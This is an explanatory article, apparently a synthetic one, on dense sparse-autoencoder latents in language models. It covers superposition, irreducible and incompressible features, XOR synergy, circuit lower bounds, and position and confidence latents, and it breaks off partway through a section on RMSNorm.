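# Always-present variables and non-decomposable computation in neural networks

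## Sparse descriptions of a network and what "dense" means

A language model computes with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, often rewrite such a list as a sum of a few parts from a very large catalogue. One part might stand for French text and another for an open quotation mark. On any given word, perhaps fifty of the roughly hundred thousand parts are active. Such a description is called sparse, and it is appealing because a person only has to study the active parts. But these catalogues usually contain some parts that are active on a large share of text, in some cases close to half, and many of those parts have no agreed meaning. Researchers don't yet know whether they mark a limit on sparse description.

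### Tokens, the residual stream and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, carries one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. The vector has 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector, written x below.

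A single unit of a network seldom has one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They looked for meaning in directions in activation space instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. If each feature corresponds to a direction, the activation vector extends further in that direction when the property is stronger, and the whole vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions.

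There can be more such directions than the vector has numbers. This is usually called superposition, as in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further ones must overlap, and a reading along one direction picks up a little of its neighbours. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

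The smallest example fits two features into a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network keeps only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that f₁ is on, −1 means that f₂ is on, and 0 means that both are off. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this decoding recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That share is 0.99 for features that are on 1% of the time, 0.57 at 30%, and zero at 50%. Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with directions 120 degrees apart. Decoding is exact when one feature is active, but the three cancel when all are equally active.

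So the argument for superposition is about rare features, and it gives no reason to think that every variable a network keeps is rare. A quantity with a value on every token would constantly interfere with anything that shared its direction, so a network might do better to give it a direction of its own.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows a trained network's features in advance, so researchers estimate them. The commonest tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary. The model itself stays fixed. An SAE has two steps:

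z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E and the constant vector b turn the activation x into a much longer vector. The function σ then sets most entries of that vector to zero and leaves none negative. Each entry of the result z is a latent. The decoder matrix D has one column per latent, the direction that the latent contributes when it is active, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of those contributions plus a constant c. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

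L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty that grows as the description becomes less sparse, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Sparsity and accuracy conflict, and the rebuilt vector is never exact. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer left between 6% and 53% of the variance of Gemma 2 2B's activations unexplained, depending on the layer.

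Researchers hope that the latents in the fitted dictionary match the features in the network, but nothing in the loss guarantees it.

SAE designs differ mainly in σ and S. The table shows three of them at work on the same encoder outputs for three latents.

| Design | Rule for each encoder output u | Source of sparsity | Outputs 2.0, 0.3, −1.0 become | Outputs 2.0, 1.8, −1.0 become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
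| ReLU | u if positive, otherwise 0 | penalty on the sum of latent values | 2.0, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 0 |
| TopK (k = 1) | u if among the k largest, otherwise 0 | the limit k itself | 2.0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.5) | u if above the threshold, otherwise 0 | penalty on the number of active latents | 2.0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 0 |

Bricken and colleagues used ReLU latents with an L1 penalty, which makes fewer latents active but also shrinks the active ones, and this harms reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. The number of active latents can then vary from token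 to token, and a latent that clears its threshold keeps its full value.

Two measures describe how sparse the outcome is. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is not zero. For example, if a dictionary has three latents that are active on 50, 6 and 4 tokens of a 100-token text, there are 60 activations in total, so L0 is 0.6 and the densities are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.04. The densities add up to L0, as they do in any dictionary. If each latent were active on 20 tokens instead, L0 would still be 0.6, but all three densities would be 0.20.

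A latent is usually called dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. The original dictionary therefore has one dense latent and the altered one has three, at the same L0. The JumpReLU penalty depends on the total amount of activity, so one latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the loss as fifty latents active on 1% each. TopK fixes the total but does not constrain how the activity is spread over the dictionary. An SAE can therefore meet its sparsity target on average and still contain latents that are active most of the time.

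### RMSNorm, the unembedding matrix and principal components

Three further pieces of machinery come up often in work on dense latents.

RMSNorm rescales a vector before a layer reads it by dividing every entry by the vector's root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry. Most versions then multiply each entry by a learned constant. Doubling the whole vector doesn't change the result, but changing the size of one entry changes how all the others are scaled. For example, the vector (3, 4, 0) has a root mean square of about 2.89 and becomes (1.04, 1.39, 0). If the last entry grows to 12, the root mean square rises to about 7.51 and the result is (0.40, 0.53, 1.60). The first two entries of the result shrink by more than half, although only the last entry of the input changed. The component along a direction can therefore influence a model's output purely through its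 size.

The unembedding matrix at the end of the model multiplies the final, normalised residual vector to give one score for each token in the vocabulary. A further step converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the same matrix shows roughly which tokens the latent makes more or less likely. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of calculation to check that a feature active on Arabic script also raised the scores of Arabic characters.

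Principal components are directions that researchers compute from a collection of activation vectors after subtracting their average. The first is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Together they form a basis, meaning that a weighted sum of them can reproduce any activation vector exactly. This description is compact when a few components hold most of the variance, but it is not sparse, because nearly every token has a nonzero coordinate on every component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token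 positions.

### Latents that are active much of the time

In 2023 researchers were hardly concerned about frequent latents. Bricken and colleagues plotted the density of every latent in their one-layer model and found two clusters in many of their dictionaries. Latents in the rarer cluster were active on about one token in ten million and almost never had a readable meaning. They called the other the "high density cluster", although its latents were active on only about one token in a hundred thousand.

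Dense latents, in the sense used here, were first reported in the newer SAE designs. Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in several SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same ones, active on about 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens. The two densest track a token's position in the text. The SAEs differed in size and other training choices, so these latents can't be explained by a single training run. Gao and colleagues also found dictionaries that were dense throughout. With k set to 512 in a space of only 768 dimensions, many latents were active much of the time and the solution began to resemble a set of principal components. This setting is extreme, and researchers normally use SAEs that are far sparser.

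Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted frequent latents in dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents active on more than 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, an earlier design that uses an L1 penalty. At a 1% threshold the difference was no longer clear, and Gated SAEs sometimes had more. The frequent JumpReLU latents tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser dictionaries. They credit Cunningham and Conerly with a similar result for TopK a month earlier. They also stress that frequent latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, even in the least sparse SAEs they trained.

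*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same phenomenon as a substantial fraction of latents active on 10% to 50% of tokens. The two descriptions differ more in tone than in substance. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 0.06% is just under 79, and one of Sun and colleagues' counts for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B implies about 105. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ, but both figures are near a hundred. The percentage depends heavily on how many rare latents are in the same dictionary.

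A hundred latents can matter a good deal because the densities of all the latents in a dictionary add up to its L0. All the dictionaries in the JumpReLU study had an L0 below 100, so the average latent's density was below 0.08%. A latent active on 30% of tokens is active about 400 times as often as that. If 79 latents were each active that often, they would make up about 24 of the fewer than 100 latents active on a typical token. At the minimum density of 10%, they would make up about 8. Explanations that list the active latents would therefore include some of these latents on almost every token, and would be incomplete wherever the meaning of one was unknown.

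A latent can be active everywhere and still have little effect. Delisle and Tan give indirect evidence that a small group of latents can nonetheless have a large effect. When latents in their SAEs were switched off one at a time, about 1% of them accounted for between 2 and 66 times their proportional share of the damage. The evidence is indirect because they selected this group for its partial alignment with the first principal component rather than for density.

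One of three interpretations of the frequent latents is that they represent always-present variables, which have a value on every input, such as a token's position in the text or the model's confidence in its next prediction. A faithful dictionary would then have to contain latents that are active often. Because latents are never negative, a variable that varies above and below its average would need two latents pointing in opposite directions, one active when the variable is above average and the other when it is below. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most frequent latents do have an opposite partner like this, and that the two are never active at the same time.

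The fitting itself may also produce frequent latents. The loss adds no penalty for concentrating activity in a few latents, and training may settle on a dictionary that does so for reasons unrelated to the network's own variables. In that case, changing σ, the penalty or the dictionary size should remove the frequent latents or replace them with others, with little reduction in accuracy.

The remaining reading is that density is a sign of computation that cannot be split, where several numbers have meaning only jointly and any list of separate parts misdescribes them. A comment under *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post proposing a penalty against frequent latents, raises a version of this possibility by asking whether such latents might be basis directions for dense subspaces or for common features with several dimensions. These latents would be active often and look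 meaningless individually. A penalty that broke them into rarer pieces could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary a less faithful description of the network. The exact meaning of "cannot be split" depends on which parts, and which ways of combining them, one allows.

These interpretations are compatible. A network may represent an always-present variable in several dimensions, and an SAE may split that variable in a way that depends on the SAE's random initialization.

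## Always active, indivisible and incompressible as three different properties

Calling part of a network irreducible can mean at least three things. The part may be dense, meaning that it is active on almost every token, so almost every list of active parts has to include it. It may be an irreducible feature, whose dimensions have meaning only together. Or it may carry out an incompressible computation, which has no description shorter than the network's own weights. Each property can occur without the others. For example, a token's position in the text is always present, but it is a single number. A list of a thousand random door codes has no shorter description, but each code is a separate entry that a network would rarely use.

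Defining density only requires counting tokens. Irreducibility and incompressibility need more careful definitions, and both depend on choices that the terms don't specify.

### When a feature splits into parts

Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed a statistical definition in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They treat a feature as a function f that assigns d numbers to each input in some subset of inputs, and they call the feature active on that subset. For example, the function that maps each integer token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active on integer tokens.

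To see whether a feature splits, one rotates and shifts its values and then cuts the list of coordinates in two:

Rf + c = (a, b)

R is an orthonormal matrix, which turns or reflects the space without stretching it, and c is a constant vector. The part a holds the first few coordinates and b holds the rest. The feature is reducible if some choice of R, c and cut makes the joint distribution of a and b satisfy at least one of these conditions:

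- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where w lies between 0 and 1 and the two terms never overlap

In a separable feature, knowing a gives no information about b. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example. In the mixture condition, δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, so the feature lies entirely within a on a share w of the active inputs and elsewhere on the rest. Their example is a dog's breed, with one direction for each breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

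All these probabilities are conditional on the feature being active, so the definition doesn't depend on how often the feature is active. A feature active on every token and one active on one token in a million can have identical conditional distributions, in which case they get the same classification.

Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two measures of degree:

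S(f) = min I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The separability index S is the minimum, over all rotations, of the mutual information I(a; b), the number of bits that the part a gives about the part b. S is zero when some rotation makes the parts independent. The ε-mixture index M is a maximum over directions v and offsets c. In two dimensions, each choice of v and c defines a line, and M is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band around any such line. The band's half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

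Suppose the seven weekdays are equally likely and sit exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon. The weekday carries 2.81 bits, and the best rotation only reduces the mutual information between the two coordinates to 1.95 bits, so the feature is far from separable. With ε at 0.1, the best band runs along one edge and contains two of the seven corners, which gives a mixture index of 0.29. The index would be 0.67 for three dog breeds at the corners of a triangle and about 0.22 for points spread evenly around a circle, so it falls as more values share the same plane.

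The same example shows a weakness in the strict definition. Seven exact points are a mixture, because the two on one edge lie on a line and the other five lie elsewhere. The weekday circle is therefore strictly reducible unless something fills the space between the corners. Scatter in real activations makes the classification less clear, so it depends on the size of an index. There is no agreed cut-off for either index. In their tests on artificial data, Engels and colleagues call 0.37 bits medium in one place and anything under 0.5 bits small in another.

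Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in GPT-2 small by grouping an SAE's latents into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its latents alone, projected them onto pairs of principal components and computed both indices. In a ranking by the product of S and 1 − M, the weekday cluster came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the indices left weekdays and years near the top but moved months to 105th. The circles therefore score high, though not highest, and the search found few other interpretable multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are scarce or whether their methods miss them.

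### How often a feature is active and whether it splits

Density and irreducibility can be set against each other in a table.

| | Splits into parts | Does not split |
|---|---|---|
| Active on few tokens | latitude and longitude of place names | the circle of weekdays |
| Active on every token | two variables with a joint normal distribution | ? |

The normal (Gaussian) distribution belongs on the left because some rotation always makes its coordinates uncorrelated, and jointly normal coordinates that are uncorrelated are independent.

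Position in the text seems to have no place in the table, because the right-hand column is informative only for features with two or more dimensions. Position is always present, but it has one dimension, so it cannot be split into a and b. This makes it irreducible by definition, which would put it in the empty cell. That irreducibility is trivial, because any single number has it, however easy the number is to understand.

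A one-dimensional variable can still have an encoding with several dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model that keeps a count to decide where to break lines of text. The count is one number, but its values lie along a rippling curve in several dimensions of the residual stream. The curve fits many values into little space while keeping neighbouring values distinguishable. Engels and colleagues cite a similar finding by Adam Yedidia, that the vectors GPT-2 learns for text positions form a helix. Such curves generally don't split, because a single number fixes all their coordinates and so makes the coordinates depend on one another. They would fill the empty cell only because of their encoding, since a single number is still enough to give the feature's meaning.

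A belief about a hidden situation is a more demanding candidate, because it needs several numbers and has a value on every token. If text comes from a process with three hidden states, a good predictor must keep a probability for each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle. Engels and colleagues cite work by Adam Shai and others, who trained a transformer on the output of a process with hidden states and found the predicted pattern of beliefs in its activations. They call it a clear case of a feature that needs several dimensions, though in a toy setting. So a variable can in principle belong in the fourth cell. Whether dense latents in large language models belong there is a separate empirical question.

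Engels and colleagues' multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis describes an activation as the sum of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Because these features are sparse, the hypothesis largely excludes irreducible features that are always active. But sparsity is an additional assumption that the definition of irreducibility doesn't require.

Even the cell with the weekday circle is open to dispute, because a circle can also be described with more parts than it has dimensions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Chris Olah replies to Engels and colleagues by separating the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. Earlier work had combined the two. A circle can satisfy the second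 claim without the first, because each point on it defines a ray from the origin, and moving outward along the ray makes the same weekday more intense. This fits what Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, where the first principal component of the weekday cluster tracked intensity and the shape was closer to a cone than to a circle.

Treating every ray as a separate one-dimensional feature would give infinitely many features, with no reason to prefer any particular set. Olah suggests continuity as a sign that the multi-dimensional description is more natural. If midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the corners has a meaning. Engels and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, with phrases such as "very late on Monday". "Very late" moved the activations along the circle towards the following day, and "very early" moved them towards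 the day before.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues instead that such shapes arise from a few one-dimensional features with correlated activations. It selects twelve month-related latents from the roughly 131,000 in an SAE and examines only how strongly each is active, ignoring their decoder directions. Curved shapes still appear, so they can't come from the arrangement of the directions. The paper selected the latents through exploratory inspection, so its result shows that a description in one-dimensional parts exists, but not that the network computes with those parts. The result also doesn't contradict Engels and colleagues, because their definition allows only as many coordinates as the feature has dimensions. For a feature in a plane, that includes rotations of the plane but not a description with twelve overlapping latents.

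The number of multi-dimensional features that researchers find also depends on the tool. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) fitted autoencoders to one layer of Qwen 3.5, a language model from Alibaba, using latents that can each cover several dimensions. Five dimensions captured most latents of one type well, but latents of another type consistently used many. Low-dimensional structure appeared only when the design required it. The paper still concludes that many features have a long tail of structure that one-dimensional descriptions leave out.

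### Independence in the data and independence under intervention

Engels and colleagues define independence as a property of a set of texts, so their definition can pick out parts that the network doesn't use and miss parts that it does.

Suppose a network tracks position and confidence, which each have variance 1 and jointly follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Each then provides 0.74 bits of information about the other. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees produces the coordinates (position + confidence)/√2 and (position − confidence)/√2, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. These are independent, so the feature is separable, but they are not the original variables, and later layers may not use either one. If the correlation were zero, every rotation would give independent parts, and the definition would not determine which to choose.

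The opposite error, in which two separate variables look irreducible, is just as easy to construct. Suppose a network keeps position on one axis and the formality of the text on another, and uses them for different purposes. If the long texts in the sample are all formal, while the short ones vary, the points might fill a triangle. No rotation turns an evenly filled triangle into a rectangle, so the pair counts as irreducible. Adding long informal texts to the sample could fill in the rectangle and make the pair count as separable, without any change to the network.

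An intervention avoids this problem because it changes one variable inside the network directly and leaves the other alone. If later layers respond to position in the same way at every level of formality, the two variables have separate effects, even if they are correlated in the data. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, though they did intervene on the weekday circle and also describe an alternative definition based on interventions. The alternative starts from a fixed set of prompts and a fixed way of reading the answer, such as taking the weekday with the highest score. A subspace qualifies if replacing its contents with those from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. It is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular subspaces that also qualify, and if running the rest of the model on each piece separately and adding the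 outputs gives the same answer as running it on both pieces together. Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical definition because the alternative can't discover features without a chosen set of prompts.

The alternative definition concerns what the network does with a feature, and this is a different matter from how the feature's values are distributed. A feature can be inseparable while the computation that reads it splits easily. If x and y are the coordinates of a point on the weekday circle, a later layer can score each day k from 0 to 6 as

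score(k) = x cos(2πk/7) + y sin(2πk/7)

and the correct day will score highest. Every score is a contribution from x plus a contribution from y. The two coordinates depend strongly on each other in the data, but the computation simply adds their effects.

Inseparable computation on separable features is also possible, and it matters more for interpretability. Even if a network represented every variable along its own direction, researchers could list the variables without knowing how the network combines them. Comments under the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discuss this problem. One describes the strong hypothesis as the claim that any mechanism can usefully be decomposed into directions that each have a specific function. Another asks whether the MLPs in a transformer, the parts of each layer that pass weighted sums of the entries in a token's vector through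 a nonlinear function such as ReLU, are already counterexamples. The answer depends on which operations a decomposition may use, and the smallest useful case has only two inputs.

### XOR and the choice of parts

XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use it to illustrate synergy, the information that several variables carry only in combination. Suppose the two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent fair coin flips. Whether x₁ is 0 or 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so x₁ alone carries 0 bits of information about the output. The same is true of x₂. The pair carries 1 bit, because x₁ and x₂ together determine the output.

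*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a general way to account for such cases. The information that two sources carry about a target is the sum of four amounts: the redundant information found in both sources, the information unique to the first, the information unique to the second, and the synergistic information available only from the two together. The information in one source alone is its unique part plus the redundant part. For XOR this sum is zero for each input, so if no amount can be negative, the whole bit must be synergistic.

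Other functions have no clear answer, because there are only three equations for the four unknown amounts. AND, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each fair input alone carries 0.31 bits about the output, and the pair carries 0.81. A common rule sets the redundant amount equal to the smaller of the single-source amounts, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. If redundancy is instead set to zero, on the grounds that independent inputs share nothing, the synergy is 0.19 bits. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which redundancy measure, parts or target to use. Computing every term also becomes impossible with many parts. Westphal and colleagues put the number of terms for nine variables at about 5 × 10²².

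The choice of parts matters even for XOR. Replacing the inputs x₁ and x₂ with x₁ and u = x₁ XOR x₂ loses no information, since x₁ and u together determine x₂. But u alone now carries the full bit about the output, so the synergy is zero, even though the function is the same and only the way its input is described has changed.

Synergy also doesn't mean that a computation resists description. XOR has an exact formula with one ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

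XOR(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The formula counts the inputs that are on and corrects the count when both are on. Each part has a plain meaning, and a network can implement the formula with very few weights.

Adding a function of x₁ to a function of x₂ can't describe XOR. If the functions are g and h, XOR requires g(0) + h(0) = 0 and g(1) + h(1) = 0, so all four values add up to 0. It also requires g(0) + h(1) = 1 and g(1) + h(0) = 1, so the same four values add up to 2, which is impossible. If multiplication is allowed, the description is simple. When each bit is written as +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, XOR is the product of the two inputs.

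The same dependence appears in the theory of Boolean circuits, which build functions from simple logical operations called gates. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) discusses a classical theorem about XOR, the function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The theorem says that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least 3(n − 1) gates to compute XOR of n inputs, not counting NOT gates. If XOR itself is a permitted gate, a chain of n − 1 is enough. For 100 inputs, that is 99 gates instead of at least 297. If the number of successive layers is fixed, circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute XOR of n inputs, even when each gate may read any number of inputs.

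A claim that a computation cannot be split is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of part and how the parts combine. Even if an SAE's sum of fixed directions fails to describe the computation or becomes dense, a description that uses products, curves or small nonlinear circuits may still succeed.

### Functions that have no short description

Incompressibility is a stronger condition than being indivisible into one particular kind of part. A computation is incompressible if no description of it in a chosen language is shorter than the network that performs it, whatever structure the description uses. Whether a computation is incompressible still depends on the language, but a general language can express products, loops, lookup tables and anything else a person might use in an explanation.

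A counting argument proves that incompressible objects exist. Claude Shannon introduced it for circuits in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). A Boolean function of n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. In *Lecture 3*, a set of university lecture notes, Rao (2021) compares this number with the number of small circuits. If a circuit's size s counts both inputs and gates, each gate has at most 3 possible operations and s choices for each of its two inputs, so there are fewer than 2^(3s log₂ s) circuits of size s. When s is 2ⁿ/(3n), the exponent is below 2ⁿ, so there are fewer circuits than functions, and some functions need larger circuits.

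For n = 20 there are 2^1,048,576 functions, but at most about 2^739,000 circuits of size 2²⁰/60, which is about 17,500. Even if each circuit computed a different function, they would cover only about one function in 2^310,000, so almost every function of 20 bits needs a larger circuit. Rao also presents Oleg Lupanov's matching result that any function of n bits can be computed by a circuit whose size is at most a constant times 2ⁿ/n. Most functions therefore need circuits nearly as large as the hardest functions do, and a circuit for one of them is little better than a table of all the function's answers.

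Incompressibility is independent of the other two properties. A thousand random four-digit door codes contain about 13,300 bits, and no method of description can reliably shorten them. A network that memorised them would contain incompressible content, but its parts would be separate and sparse, with one entry per door and most entries inactive at any moment. Olah raises the possibility that real networks contain many "memorization features" of this sort, each extremely rare. Conversely, the XOR of 100 bits is indivisible, since no group of 99 inputs carries any information about the output, but the whole function can be described in one sentence.

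The counting argument shows that most functions are incompressible, but it doesn't imply that trained networks probably compute incompressible functions. It implies the opposite when applied to a network's inputs and outputs. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences, so a typical yes-or-no function of three tokens takes about 125 trillion bits to write down. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes only 16 billion bits, so it can't compute a typical function of even three tokens. The function it does compute is one of the tiny minority with a comparatively short description, namely the network itself.

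The remaining question is whether the network has a description much shorter than its weights. A counting argument again applies: among all possible settings of the weights, fewer than one in 500 have a description even ten bits shorter than the full list. But training adjusts the weights to fit text, which has a great deal of structure, rather than choosing them at random. Many settings also compute the same function, since reordering the neurons inside an MLP changes the list of weights but not the output. Training may also avoid the most synergistic functions at first. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that when single inputs carry almost no information about a target, training gets almost no signal about how to adjust single weights, and so begins with redundant representations. This conjecture has only partial experimental support.

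A researcher who has failed to find a short description of a network's computation has no general method for proving that none exists, because the known proofs that particular functions are hard are extremely weak for general circuits. Carmosino and colleagues stress that counting shows only that hard functions exist and doesn't identify one. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that the best lower bound for an explicitly described function, from a recent preprint, is about 3.5n gates for n inputs when any two-input gate is allowed. With 20 inputs that would be around 70 gates, whereas counting guarantees that almost every function needs about 17,500. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has proved that any function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, needs more than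 a constant multiple of n gates.

Computer scientists study restricted circuits, such as those with a fixed number of layers, because they can prove strong results about them. XOR of n inputs needs exponentially many gates at fixed depth but only 3(n − 1) without that restriction. A proof that accurate sparse explanations have a minimum length would probably need a similar restriction. It would fix the form of the dictionary and the rule for combining its entries, then show that every description of that form is long or inaccurate. The result would hold only for that form, and a different kind of description might still be short.

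## Position, confidence and other variables present on most inputs

A latent that is active on a third of all tokens may carry a quantity that every token has, such as its position in the text, or it may stand for a common category, such as nouns and verbs. Researchers can't tell which from density alone, so they have to test what each latent responds to. Sun and colleagues did this for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They took published SAEs for the residual stream at every layer, each with about 16,000 latents, and used automated tests to sort the dense latents into six classes.

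| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off | Where the class appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | 0.4 in either direction | sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, whole text throughout |
| Nullspace | share of the encoder vector's length that lies in ten directions the unembedding nearly ignores | 0.2 | last layers |
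| Meaningful word | how well the token's part of speech predicts whether the latent is active | 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | early layers |
| Alphabet | share of the 100 tokens it raises most, or lowers most, that begin with the same character | 90% | final layer |
| Context-binding | share of changed continuations that change in the intended direction under steering | 0.75 | middle layers |
| Principal component | cosine similarity with the first principal component | 0.75 | one pair of latents |

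Position and confidence both have a value on every token, and some nullspace latents encode confidence. Content words and initial letters are categories that apply to many tokens. Context-binding latents fit neither description, because their meaning seems to change from one text to the next.

Sun and colleagues chose cut-offs they considered reasonable for drawing a chart. When a latent passed two tests, they put it in the class whose test they trusted more. The class sizes are therefore approximate.

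### Position in the text

Of the two position latents that Gao and colleagues repeatedly found in GPT-2 small, the denser one grows stronger towards the end of the text, and the other grows stronger towards the beginning, except on the first token. The SAEs processed texts of only 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues suspect that both latents would be active more often if TopK didn't remove their lower values. If so, their densities of 40% and 35% partly reflect the SAE's cut-off.

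Two other latents that recur in these SAEs are harder to classify. One has a value of about 14.7 on the first token of a text and much smaller values on many other tokens. It is active on about 30% of tokens, but first tokens make up only 1.6% (1 in 64), so about 95% of its activations have no clear meaning. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these activations are interference from overlapping directions. The other latent is strongest on repetitive text, such as series of dates or chess notation, but a random sample of its activations looks unrelated to repetition. A latent can thus be dense even when its interpretable activations are rare.

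For Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues used correlation instead of inspection. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected each activation vector onto the decoder direction of each dense latent. They then correlated the projections with each token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text, which stand in for position in the sentence, the paragraph and the whole text. The projection has a value even where the latent is below its threshold and outputs zero, so the test also covers tokens where the latent is inactive.

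The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the projection always rises with distance, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no steady trend. It uses only the order of the values, so a curve that always rises scores the same as a rising straight line. A direction whose value rises and falls several times along a text would score near zero, so the test can miss a position that the model encodes on a winding curve. The cut-off of 0.4 is lenient, since it leaves up to 84% of the variance in the ranks unexplained. But the latents above it formed groups visibly separate from the rest, and examples of their activity matched the label.

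In one example from layer 5, a paragraph latent did not respond to newlines that Sun and colleagues had inserted purely as formatting. It seems to track real paragraph breaks, so distance from a newline is only a rough proxy for what the latent carries. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because paragraphs usually end with a full stop, and some latents may mix the two.

Sun and colleagues argue that it is useful for a model to keep position in a fixed direction on every token, because predicting the full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the token is. This is plausible, but a correlation can show only that position is readable from these directions. Showing that later layers use them would require an intervention.

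### How RMSNorm lets a model adjust its confidence

Confidence here means how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are. Entropy measures the opposite. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens each have half. The confidence a chatbot states in words, such as "I am 90% sure", is a different quantity. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) discusses whether it is a readout of the token probabilities.

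In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ranked 768 perpendicular directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix scales them. The scaling drops to almost nothing around direction 755, so anything a layer writes into the last dozen or so directions has almost no direct effect on any token's score. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space.

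Writing there can still change the output. Let the final residual vector be u + n, where n is the part in the effective null space and u is everything else. If W is the unembedding matrix, with any learned constants of RMSNorm folded into it, and d is the number of entries in the vector, then

scores = W(u + n)/r ≈ Wu/r

r² = (‖u‖² + ‖n‖²)/d

The part n drops out of the numerator but stays in r, the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by. This has the following consequences when a layer writes more into the null space:

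1. The length of n grows, and r grows with it.
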